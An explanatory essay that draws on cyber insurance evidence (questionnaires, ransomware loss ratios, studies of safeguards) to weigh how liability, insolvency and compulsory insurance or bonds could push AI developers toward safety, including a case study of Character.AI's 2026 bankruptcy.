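Insurers dropped most of these audits as the market grew. In 2018 the median loss ratio (the cost of claims divided by premiums) was 35% in US cyber insurance, compared with 62% in property and casualty insurance. Such profits attracted new insurers. Customers could then choose the one with the shortest questionnaire and the fewest demands, so an insurer that insisted on an audit risked losing them.

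US insurers have to file many of their forms and pricing formulas with state regulators, which lets outsiders study how they set premiums. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California from 2007 to 2017. The filings contained 34 different questionnaires, with a median of 26 questions each. Insurers asked a lot about how much sensitive data a company held but little about its technology, and only one insurer asked about its security budget. They usually asked whether a company had a written security policy without asking what was in it.

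In 56 of the filings, insurers explained how they set their prices. Many admitted that they had no reliable data on losses. Some copied their competitors' rates, and one used ten years of claims in fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage money for others, to predict how cyber claims would grow.

The filings also included 69 pricing formulas. According to *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, 19 set a flat rate and 11 adjusted the price for standard factors such as a company's size and industry. The other 39, more than half, also took account of the company's answers about security, so they put some price on safeguards.

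The difference in premium could be small, though. Slides by Romanosky and colleagues show a formula that multiplies a base premium by a series of factors. A company that had a security policy and reviewed it every year received a factor of 0.80 to 0.90, while a company that did neither received 1.10 to 1.20. On a base premium of $5,000, the difference is $1,000 to $2,000 a year. That might persuade a company to write a security policy, but it would not pay for an engineer to carry it out.

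### The ransomware losses

For most of this period, claims came mainly from thefts of personal data at large companies. Around 2018, ransomware became the main source of losses. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them, attacked companies of every size. The table shows the loss ratios that Woods and Wolff collected for the four largest US cyber insurers of 2018.

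| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | 29% | 28% | 61% | 77% | 54% |
| AXA | 57% | 66% | 98% | 87% | 66% |
| AIG | 36% | 55% | 101% | 131% | 48% |
| Travelers | 23% | 32% | 86% | 73% | 35% |

In 2021, AIG's cyber insurance claims cost it $1.31 for every dollar of premium. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers had not foreseen the surge in claims and doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. Insurers also sold less cover to some industries, including health care and education, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Cyber Insurance*.

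Insurers also began to demand particular safeguards. The insurance broker Marsh drew up a list of 12, and a company that lacked any of them risked being refused cover. One was multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Some newer insurers scanned customers' systems from the internet instead of relying on what customers told them. One of these insurers reported that its ransomware claims fell by 65% between April and September 2020 after it warned customers about weaknesses that gangs were exploiting. The figure has no comparison group, so other causes may explain part of the fall.

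Loss ratios improved in 2022, partly because premiums had risen. But the four insurers' figures imply that their total claims also fell by about a quarter, from roughly $1.2bn to $0.9bn, while their premiums rose by 28%. Better safeguards may have helped, but the insurers may also have been selling less cover per dollar of premium, and Woods and Wolff suggest the war in Ukraine may have disrupted the gangs.

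### Which safeguards predict fewer claims?

Insurers had little evidence about which safeguards worked when they chose which ones to demand. One insurer told researchers that it had rebuilt its ransomware model after the losses of 2020, but "it was from my understanding and not from real data."

The industry itself produced better data in 2023. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, matched customers' security questionnaires with claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. It then divided the chance of an incident at companies without a safeguard by the chance at companies with it, so a ratio of 2 means that companies without the safeguard were twice as likely to have an incident.

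| Safeguard | Risk without it ÷ risk with it | Companies using it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (software that enforces secure settings) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Limits on employees' administrator rights | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on each device | 2.23 | 82% |
| Fixing serious software flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Yearly tests with fake phishing emails | 1.76 | 89% |
| MFA for remote, administrator and sensitive access | 1.44 | Not reported |

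These ratios probably overstate how much some safeguards help. Since 96% of companies used hardening, its ratio depends on the few that did not, and those companies may have neglected much else. Marsh McLennan tested each safeguard separately, so it could not separate its effect from that of other safeguards that careful companies also use. MFA performed worse than insurers had expected. Companies that used it for only one of the three purposes saw little or no benefit.

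The best independent evidence comes from Israel. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues) used a compulsory government survey covering 2019 and 2020. At first, companies with more safeguards seemed to suffer more attacks, because many companies add safeguards after an attack and attackers prefer certain targets. To address this, the study used a reason for having safeguards that predated the attacks, a 2017 government security directive. It compared the 384 companies that said they had fully implemented the directive with 609 that knew about it but had not.

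The first group used 15.8 of 20 listed safeguards on average, and 42% had dealt with an attack in the past year. The second group used 14.7, and 49% had dealt with one. Dividing the 7-point difference by the 1.1 extra safeguards gives a crude estimate of 6 percentage points less risk per safeguard. After adjusting for company size, industry and other differences, Gandal and colleagues estimated that six basic safeguards, including MFA and prompt updates, cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the companies most at risk.

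This result holds only if the directive affected attacks solely through the safeguards in the survey. Companies that follow government advice may also be more careful in ways the survey did not measure. The survey counted both successful attacks and attempted ones that a security team had to handle, so the estimate does not show how much money the safeguards saved.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review by Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour, compared 11 industry studies and 7 academic ones. Woods and Seymour both had ties to the cyber insurer Coalition. They found that the most effective measures were reducing the number of ways into a system and fixing flaws quickly, and that how well a company used a safeguard mattered more than whether it had one. For example, multi-factor authentication cut the risk of attackers taking over an individual account by 99% in a Microsoft study,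 but had a much smaller effect across whole companies in Marsh McLennan's data.

A company's size can predict attacks better than its safeguards do. In one study in the review, the number of websites and internet addresses a hosting company managed explained 71% of the variation in criminal misuse of its network. Dozens of security measures explained only another 3%. An insurer can therefore predict its total claims fairly well from its customers' size alone.

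### Schwarcz and Wolff's case against relying on insurers

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' risk and that AI insurers would probably do worse. Part of the problem was that cyber insurers lacked data on attacks. US law required companies to report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks, and many victims kept quiet to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods, so insurers' past claims were a poor guide to future ones.

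Questionnaires did not fill the gap, because they missed details such as how a company had set up its MFA. Insurers mostly set premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that spent more on security often saved little on its premium. This is consistent with the 39 pricing formulas that took account of security, because a formula can include security answers and still give them little weight, as in the example of the written policy.

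Insurers used lawyers to keep investigators' findings out of court, which left gaps in the insurers' own records. Even an insurer that had paid for many breaches might not know which safeguards had failed. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) concludes that most policies encourage companies to manage the consequences of an attack.

The law also weakened insurers' incentive to prevent breaches. US courts have often dismissed claims from people whose data had been stolen but not yet misused, so companies and their insurers did not pay for much of the harm from breaches.

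Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to be harder with AI. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used a model, in which case the incident will not appear in any record of AI losses. Experts also agree less about how to make a model safe than about how to secure a network. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study.

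Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments collect the data. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff think Congress could have done so twenty years earlier if it had not expected insurers to collect the data. RAND, a research organization, also called for better collection of incident data in June 2025 (Livesay, 2025, *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*).

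### How strong are the replies?

The spread of MFA is the best example of insurers changing what companies do. By 2025, 90% to 100% of companies in Marsh's data used it, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk*. Insurers probably caused some of the increase by making MFA a condition of cover, but software companies and regulators were promoting it at the same time, and the adoption figures do not measure the insurers' share.

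Companies that adopt MFA also do not always use it well. NetDiligence (2026), a cyber risk company that consults investigators and police, reported that attackers routinely get past weak versions, such as codes sent by text message. In Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), companies with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than other companies with MFA. An insurer that only asks whether a customer has MFA cannot reward customers for using stronger versions.

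Newer ways of collecting data could help. Some insurers now work with cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft, which can report directly whether a customer has switched on MFA. The insurer can check at any time of year without relying on the customer's answers. But cloud companies can report mostly on settings, so insurers still use questionnaires to learn how a customer manages security.

Trout defends the insurers' pricing. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3bn, yet the loss ratio for US cyber insurance that year was only 32.4%. CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024 cost insurers between $400m and $1.5bn and did not lead to large price rises. Trout blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers.

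The pandemic can explain only part of those losses. Loss ratios at AIG, AXA and Travelers were already rising in 2019, and ransomware had begun to spread before then. NotPetya is also weak evidence of good pricing, because the drug maker Merck alone claimed $1.4bn under its property insurance, and such claims do not count toward cyber insurers' loss ratios. By Trout's standard, a ratio below 40% suggests that insurers were charging too much.

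Even if Trout is right about total losses, that would not answer Schwarcz and Wolff's main complaint that premiums did not reward careful customers. Trout accepts that the totals are weak evidence of whether each customer's price was accurate, and that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes helped keep cyber insurance profitable.

The evidence suggests that some safeguards work and that insurers can get companies to adopt a few of them, but it doesn't show that cyber insurance makes the companies that buy it safer. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, went further in a public comment in May, saying that cyber insurance was failing to improve companies' security behavior.

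### False answers and acts of war

An insurer that relies on a customer's answers can ask a court to cancel the policy after a loss if those answers were false. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication to protect access to its systems. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers found that the company had used it only to protect its firewall. In *Travelers v. International Control Services*, the insurer asked a federal court to treat the policy as if it had never existed, and the company soon agreed.

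The threat of losing all cover gives companies a strong reason to answer honestly, but Travelers discovered the problem too late to prevent this attack. If an AI start-up lied about its safety tests and then caused more harm than it could pay for, canceling its policy would take money from the victims as well as from the start-up.

A policy's wording can also determine who pays for a catastrophe. The US government blamed the NotPetya cyberattack on Russia's military, which had aimed it at Ukraine. Merck's insurers refused to pay its $1.4bn claim for damage from the attack because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action." In *Merck v. Ace*, a New Jersey court ruled in December 2021 that this exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a civilian company far from any fighting. An appeals court agreed in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024.

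Insurers responded by rewriting their exclusions. From March 2023, the Lloyd's of London market required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. A company may therefore have cover for ordinary ransomware but not for the largest attacks. AI insurers could likewise exclude catastrophes.

The rise in AI-aided attacks in autumn 2026 will test cyber insurance again. It followed a period of weaker demand. FDD reports that US premiums fell by 7% in 2024, while the number of policies hardly changed. Cyber policies usually last a year, so many companies will not face new prices or requirements until they renew in 2027. If insurers react as they did to ransomware, they will demand better safeguards only after paying for the losses.

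### What carries over to AI developers

AI insurers will face several of the problems that cyber insurers have faced. Competition will tempt them to inspect less, and customers can satisfy a checklist without becoming much safer. Criminals who misuse models will change their methods, as ransomware gangs did, so a safeguard that earns a discount one year may be useless the next.

Some of these problems are worse for AI because there are few leading developers. Woods and Wolff note that insurers find small companies easier to model, because there are many of them and they use similar software. Large companies are few and have unusual systems. Even with perfect records, an insurer could not estimate the value of a safeguard from the claims of five or ten developers.

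On the other hand, an insurer with so few customers could afford to examine each one closely. The $300m policy in the earlier example cost $30m a year. If the insurer spent 30 cents of each premium dollar on preventing losses, as the best cyber insurers reportedly did in 2000, it would have $9m a year to pay engineers to examine one developer's models and safeguards.

Since 2014, more than 20 security companies have also offered warranties that pay customers if a product fails to stop an attack, an approach that could suit AI developers. The seller can monitor its own product and loses money when the product fails. But customers can often claim less than the advertised amount. The backup company Rubrik advertised a $5m warranty, but customers storing 500 terabytes or less could get only $250,000. A similar warranty from an AI developer would make it bear some of its customers' losses but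 pay nothing to people who aren't customers.

The two markets differ most in how much of the harm falls on outsiders. In the filings that Romanosky and colleagues studied, the most commonly covered costs included notifying customers, repairing a company's reputation and investigating the attack. Most of these are the buyer's own costs, and the buyer also suffers losses that its policy does not cover, so it has a reason to prevent attacks even when insured. If an AI developer's model helps criminals shut down a hospital, the developer may lose nothing unless the hospital sues and wins.

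An insurer would then have the same reason as cyber insurers to spend on lawyers instead of safeguards. In the release example, the severe harm has an expected cost of $200m. If victims win a quarter of the time, the expected damages are $50m. The $300m safeguard halves the chance of the harm, saving $25m in expected damages. Legal work that halves the victims' chance of winning saves the same amount, probably at a much lower cost, but it does nothing to make the hospital less likely to shut down.

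## What changes when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay?

A developer that loses in court may not pay in full, because it cannot pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this limit also weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. For someone with $30,000, a liability of $30,000 or $100,000 would take everything they have, so the additional $70,000 gives them no further reason to be careful.

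In the earlier model of care under strict liability, a firm whose assets y are smaller than the harm h minimizes x + p(x)y instead of the full cost to society, x + p(x)h, so it takes too little care.

This is why the developer in the release example refuses the $300m safeguard even if victims always win. Without insurance, the safeguard saves it $100m in expected damages from the severe harm and only $25m from the catastrophe (0.05% of its $50bn in assets).

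### Too much activity and too little insurance

The same limit makes risky projects look cheaper than they are. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100m of assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the utility cannot lose more than $100m. In the release example, the developer's expected damages without the safeguard are $250m, while the expected harm is $1.2bn. If the model is worth $600m to the developer and nothing to anyone else, the developer expects to gain $350m from releasing it, even though the release creates an expected net loss to society of $600m.

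Firms that cannot pay for all the harm also have less reason to insure against it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for damages they would otherwise escape. Full cover against the catastrophe would cost the developer at least $1bn a year (0.1% of $1,000bn), of which $950m would pay for damages beyond its assets. Without insurance, the developer would lose an average of only $50m a year to the catastrophe.

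Shavell proves that when the possible harm exceeds a firm's assets, a firm indifferent to risk will buy no cover, even at a price equal to the expected claims. A firm that dislikes risk will buy cover only if its assets are above a certain level. The missing insurance affects safety as well as compensation, because a premium based on the whole harm would have made the firm take all of that harm into account. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines the two legal responses named in its title, which can improve firms' decisions but may also keep some firms with few assets out of the activity.

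Negligence can make a firm with limited assets more careful than strict liability does. Under strict liability, the safeguard only halves the developer's expected damages. Under negligence, a developer that takes the required care owes nothing, so the safeguard would save it the whole $250m, which is still less than the $300m price. A developer would buy the safeguard under negligence if it had just over $100bn of assets, but under strict liability only if it had more than $400bn. The drawback of negligence is that a careful developer pays nothing for the $600m of residual risk.

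### When a firm near insolvency overspends on care

Shavell's 1986 model treats care as effort, which does not use up money that victims could claim. Most AI safeguards do cost money. The economist T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that when care costs money, a firm with limited assets can spend more on it, and in theory even too much.

Suppose a company with $80m of assets has a 60% chance of causing $100m of harm, and a $12m safeguard would lower the chance to 50%. The safeguard prevents only $10m of expected harm, so it is not worth its cost to society, but the company still gains by buying it. Without the safeguard, the company has a 40% chance of keeping $80m, worth $32m on average. With it, the company has a 50% chance of keeping $68m, worth $34m. If the accident happens anyway, the victims receive $68m instead of $80m.

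*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's result. Under negligence, a careful firm keeps its assets after an accident and so bears the full cost of its care, whereas under strict liability its victims may bear part of that cost.

The exception hardly matters for rare disasters. Trout notes that it applies only to care that makes accidents less likely, not less severe, and that it weakens as the probability of harm falls. The developer in the release example would have a 0.05% chance of bankruptcy after buying the safeguard, so its victims would bear on average only $150,000 of the safeguard's $300m cost, far too little to change the developer's decision.

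### Arranging to be unable to pay

A start-up may be unable to pay for an accident simply because it is small. A company can also arrange its finances so that victims could reach less of its money, a practice called strategic insolvency.

A company can limit what it would have to pay for harm by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with few assets. A parent company usually does not owe its subsidiary's debts, so if the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent loses only what it invested. Spinning off a risky product into a separate company can have a similar effect. The same shareholders can own and profit from both companies, but people harmed by the product generally cannot claim the original company's assets.

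Secured debt can also put money out of victims' reach. A lender with a claim on particular property, such as a data center, is paid from that property before victims are. Victims lose out if the company pays the borrowed cash to shareholders, but if the company keeps the cash, they can claim that instead.

The table applies these methods to the release example, under strict liability and without insurance.

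| What the developer does | Assets that victims could reach | Expected damages it pays | Expected damages saved by the $300m safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50bn | $250m | $125m |
| Borrows $45bn against its assets and pays it to shareholders | $5bn | $105m | $52.5m |
| Releases the model through a subsidiary with $1bn | $1bn | $21m | $10.5m |

With the subsidiary, the developer's exposure share falls from 21% to less than 2%. The safeguard is then worth less than a tenth as much to the developer, although the model is just as dangerous.

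Companies also use subsidiaries and secured loans for ordinary reasons. A subsidiary can make it easier to operate in another country, and a secured loan usually carries a lower interest rate. Using them is therefore weak evidence that a company wants to avoid paying victims. It would be stronger evidence if the company learned of a danger and then moved money to its owners without another good reason.

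Business partners can make it impractical to operate through a subsidiary with few assets, since a supplier of computing power will not want to sign a contract worth billions of dollars with a company that might be unable to pay. But the supplier can protect itself by asking the parent company for a guarantee, while accident victims can't ask for one because they don't know in advance that they will be victims.

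### Evidence from hazardous industries

The best evidence that firms respond to these incentives comes from industries that expose workers to toxic substances. The resulting illnesses can take decades to appear, so a small company may earn its profits and close before anyone sues.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins tested whether the wish to avoid liability encouraged small companies in hazardous industries. They compared growth in the number of small companies across industries with different levels of hazard to workers. They estimated that this wish had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

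This pattern fits strategic insolvency, but Ringleb and Wiggins had to infer the motive from where small companies grew. Hazardous industries may have attracted small companies for other reasons, such as lighter enforcement of safety rules. The study also counts companies, so it does not show how much less careful the small ones were.

In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel measured how limiting parent companies' liability affects pollution. They used a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, which limited when a parent company has to pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. Because courts in some parts of the country had previously held parents liable more readily, the decision gave new protection to the parents of some plants and changed little for others.

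Akey and Appel compared the two groups before and after the decision. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The increase seemed to come from lower investment in technology to reduce pollution rather than from higher production. In the terms used for AI developers, the companies took less care and kept their activity about the same.

This is stronger evidence than the count of small companies, because a court, not the companies, changed the parents' liability. But it concerns regular emissions, which a plant's managers can measure every year, so we can't infer from it how much an AI developer would cut its spending on preventing a disaster that has never happened. The effect was also modest, perhaps because the subsidiaries still had their own assets to lose and had to obey environmental regulations.

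### What the largest developers could lose

The largest AI developers have far more money than a small start-up. At the end of 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, held about $96bn in cash and securities they could easily sell, and Meta held about $78bn, according to the companies' annual reports. Both have spent heavily on data centers since then, so these figures show the scale of their resources, not what they could pay today.

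Alphabet's $96bn in cash and securities would have paid for the NotPetya cyberattack more than nine times over. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses two larger disasters as benchmarks, Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic. Katrina caused an estimated $125bn of damage. Alphabet could have paid for about three quarters of that from its $96bn, and its 2024 profit of $100bn would have more than covered the rest. The pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and the $96bn would have covered only 0.6% of that.

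Friedman is right that no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. But a company of Alphabet's size could pay damages for a $10bn cyberattack. For harms of that size, the main obstacle to making it pay is that the case would be hard to win.

Alphabet's market value passed $3 trillion in September 2025, but victims of a catastrophe could collect far less than that. Most of a technology company's market value comes from the future profits investors expect, and a disaster could wipe out many of those. The company could sell new shares to pay victims, but only at the lower price investors would offer after the disaster.

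A company's market value still affects how careful it is, because shareholders lose that value if damages bankrupt the company. Suppose the developer in the release example has $50bn of assets but a market value of $1,000bn, and that the catastrophe would leave its shares worthless. By halving the chance of the catastrophe, the safeguard saves shareholders $500m on average. It also saves them $100m on the severe harm, which makes it worth $600m to them in total. The developer therefore buys it, even though victims of the catastrophe would receive only a fraction of their losses.

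| What shareholders would lose in the catastrophe | Value of the $300m safeguard if victims always win | Value if victims win a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $50bn | $125m | $31m |
| $100bn | $150m | $38m |
| $400bn | $300m | $75m |
| $1,000bn | $600m | $150m |

The last column assumes that shareholders lose money only when victims win in court. If a catastrophe would ruin the company whatever the courts decided, perhaps because customers left or the government shut it down, shareholders would have more reason to pay for safety. Managers may also want the company to survive so that they keep their jobs.

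A high market value makes the judgment-proof problem less serious for the largest developers than their cash alone would suggest. But it gives them no reason to care about the difference between a catastrophe just large enough to bankrupt them and one ten times worse. Part of that value may depend on releasing models before competitors do. Shareholders who would pay $300m for a safeguard might refuse to delay a release by six months if they thought the delay would cost them $100bn.

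The company a victim can sue may also be poorer than its corporate group. If the law treats a subsidiary as the developer, the parent's cash and market value matter only if a court can make the parent pay or the parent chooses to rescue its subsidiary.

### If the government is expected to help

Developers may also expect the government to pay. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for when a company takes less care because it expects a bailout or subsidy to limit its losses. A government might rescue an AI developer because hospitals, banks or the armed forces depend on its models.

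A government rescue removes part of the shareholders' reason to prevent a disaster if it keeps the company going and lets them keep their shares. If the government instead compensates the victims and lets the shareholders lose everything, the developer has as much to lose as it would without a rescue.

For a developer with $1,000bn at stake, the safeguard is worth $600m if shareholders expect no rescue. If they think there is a 50% chance that the government would save their whole stake after a catastrophe, the value falls to $350m. Above a 60% chance, it falls below $300m and the developer no longer buys the safeguard. The effect is much smaller for a developer with only $50bn at stake, because protection against the catastrophe accounts for only $25m of the safeguard's $125m value. Expecting a rescue therefore weakens the incentive to buy safeguards most at companies whose high market value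 would otherwise make them careful.

A government might have good reasons to keep a developer in business after it caused a disaster. Friedman suggests that the developer might be close to a major safety breakthrough, or that its staff and technology could end up with a less scrupulous company or a foreign rival. The government could keep the company running without protecting its shareholders, for instance by taking it over or selling it to a new owner. But if officials had only days to arrange a rescue, they might find it easier to lend the company money and leave its ownership unchanged.

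It is unknown how likely AI developers think a government rescue is. The possibility can influence them even without a formal promise, and they might not believe a government that said it would never help.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Smaller developers can lack the money to pay for much smaller harms. Character.AI, the chatbot company in the Florida case over a teenager's suicide, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Several families had sued it, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

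Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1bn in March 2023 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The winning bids in its December 2026 bankruptcy auction totaled only about $52m. Smirks and Pangs bid just over $32m for the chatbot platform. Disney bid $20m for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Anyone who had relied on the 2023 valuation would have greatly overestimated what the company could pay its victims.

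The available figures suggest that Character.AI failed mainly because it cost too much to run. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's report on the chief executive's court declaration, says monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3m. In 2025, the company spent $10m a month on computing power alone. By August 2026, it was losing $8m to $9m a month.

The company told the court that possible costs from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators had contributed to its problems. The lawsuits may have brought the bankruptcy forward, but with these losses the company could have run out of money even without the lawsuits. These figures are not evidence that it went bankrupt to avoid paying the families.

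Dupré reports that Google provided $2.7bn in a 2024 deal with Character.AI, whose founders and dozens of employees left for Google as part of the deal. Weeks later, a teenager's mother sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. If much of the money went to shareholders, less was left for people with later claims, though the order of events does not show that anyone made the deal to avoid those claims.

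How much claimants will recover is still uncertain. Character.AI has asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when its bid was $10m, also required a court finding that the buyer was not liable for users' interactions with the chatbots before the sale (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). If the court approves similar terms at the hearing planned for December 7 and 8, people with existing claims will be able to recover only from the money left in the bankrupt company, any insurance that covers them and any other defendants.

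That money may not cover the company's debts. Only $24.7m of the bid from Smirks and Pangs is in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). With Disney's $20m, the cash comes to $44.7m. The company had more than $50m of debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

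In a US bankruptcy, secured lenders have first claim on their collateral, and bankruptcy costs and certain other debts come ahead of ordinary claims. Injured people usually share what remains with suppliers and other unsecured creditors, in proportion to what the company owes each. If $20m remained to pay $100m of such claims, each creditor would receive 20 cents for every dollar owed.

The chatbots will probably continue under their new owner, Smirks and Pangs. That company was registered only on November 13 and belongs to a venture capital fund, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Investors often set up a new company to make a purchase, so this is not a sign of bad faith. But anyone the chatbots harm next year may be able to collect only from that company's assets and insurance, however much money the fund has elsewhere.

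## Which rules stop developers from escaping through insolvency?

If a developer could not pay for the harm it might cause, lawmakers can bar it from the business or make someone else pay the shortfall. Anyone who might have to pay has a reason to monitor the developer, so the rule lawmakers choose determines who monitors it.

| Rule | Who pays what the developer can't | What they can do about the risk |
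|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets | Nobody | Nothing |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, up to the policy limit | Inspect, charge more or refuse cover |
| Bond posted in advance | The company that guarantees the bond | Demand collateral or refuse to guarantee it |
| Extended liability | A parent company, lenders or shareholders | Replace managers, set loan terms or sell shares |
| Shared liability | Other AI developers | Agree on safety standards and audit one another |

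### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A minimum asset rule would let a developer release advanced models only if it had enough assets to pay for a certain amount of harm. In 2005, Shavell compared this kind of rule with compulsory insurance. An asset rule keeps out the firms with the least reason to be careful, but it also keeps out some whose projects are worth more than the harm they would cause. The best requirement is always lower than the full harm, because a firm that could pay for 99% of the harm has almost the right incentives, so society loses very little by letting it in and may gain a useful project.

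Compulsory insurance can separate good projects from bad ones better than a minimum asset requirement can. In one of Shavell's examples, restated in millions of dollars, a project has a 10% chance of causing $100m of harm whatever anyone does. The project is worth $5m to two thirds of firms and $15m to the rest. The expected harm is $10m, so only the $15m projects should go ahead. A firm with less than $50m in assets would go ahead with a $5m project, because its expected damages are below $5m. Requiring firms to hold $50m in assets stops this, but it also stops every poorer firm with a $15m project. If the law instead requires $100m of cover, the premium is $10m. Only firms with $15m projects will pay it, and they need only $10m in assets to do so.

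Insurance can also make firms more careful if the insurer can see their precautions. Without insurance, the $300m safeguard in the release example is worth $125m to the developer. Suppose the law requires $100bn of cover in addition to the developer's $50bn of assets, and the premium equals the expected claims. The safeguard cuts the premium from $300m to $150m. It also saves the developer $25m on its own assets, so it is now worth $175m. To raise its value to the full $300m, the law would have to require about $350bn of cover, more than a thousand times the amount reported for OpenAI.

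If the insurer cannot see the safeguard and charges a fixed premium, the same $100bn policy makes the developer less careful. The insurer would pay for all of the severe harm, so the safeguard would save the developer only $25m. Lawmakers could avoid most of this effect by requiring cover only for losses above the developer's own assets. The developer would then still pay for the severe harm and lose everything in the catastrophe, so the safeguard would still save it $125m.

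Even cover of that kind can weaken a firm's incentive to take precautions, because a firm that has paid a premium has less left to lose. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $50m that could cause $100m of harm and can spend $2.49m to cut the chance from 15% to 10%. Without insurance, the firm takes the precaution because it saves $2.5m in expected damages. If the law makes it buy enough cover to bring its assets and insurance up to about $87m, the premium leaves it with at most $46.3m. The precaution then saves only $2.3m, so the firm no longer takes it. An asset requirement would not have this effect. The problem should be small for a developer with $50bn, but it could matter for a start-up that spends much of its cash on insurance.

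Shavell's model covers care that prevents accidents. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, study care that makes accidents less severe, and find that banning anyone who could not pay in full for the harm from the activity can be best.

Both rules could keep new companies out and protect the largest developers from competition. Shavell replies that firms, unlike drivers, can borrow against their future profits to pay a premium, so a fair premium need not stop a profitable firm from entering. Weil goes further, arguing that the system is working if a developer cannot afford the premium for what it does. Both replies assume that the premium is about right, but an insurer that knows little about a start-up may charge it far more than its expected claims. Even a fair premium can stop a useful model if most of the benefit goes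 to customers.

Weil prefers insurers to auditors whom developers choose and pay, mainly because insurers lose their own money if they misjudge the risk. Compulsory insurance would also require little AI expertise from the government, because officials would set the amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, while the insurers would judge which models were safe. But a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too, so premiums would not reflect that risk. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the most extreme risks.

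### Bonds and the Texas oil drillers

A bond keeps money within victims' reach. It is either money that a firm sets aside before it starts a risky activity, or a promise by another company, called a surety, to pay if the firm does not. In the earlier example, releasing the model through a subsidiary with $1bn cut the safeguard's value to $10.5m. If the law required the developer to set aside $10bn of its own money for each release, the safeguard would be worth at least $105m, however much money the developer moved elsewhere.

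A bond also helps if a developer moves abroad to avoid strict rules. A government can require one from any company that sells in its market and hold the money at home, so victims don't have to recover assets from another country. The government has less power over a foreign developer that sells nothing there but lets anyone download its models.

The best evidence on bonds comes from oil and gas. An unplugged well can leak into groundwater, and plugging one typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small driller could take the profits, go bankrupt and leave the state with an "orphan" well. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every driller to have financial backing for these costs. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers base the price on a driller's ability to pay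 and its safety record.

The rule applied to each driller when it renewed its yearly license between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state had assigned the renewal months, Judson Boomhower could compare drillers that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). The table, from the paper's online appendix, shows the share of drillers that left the industry.

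| Size of driller | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

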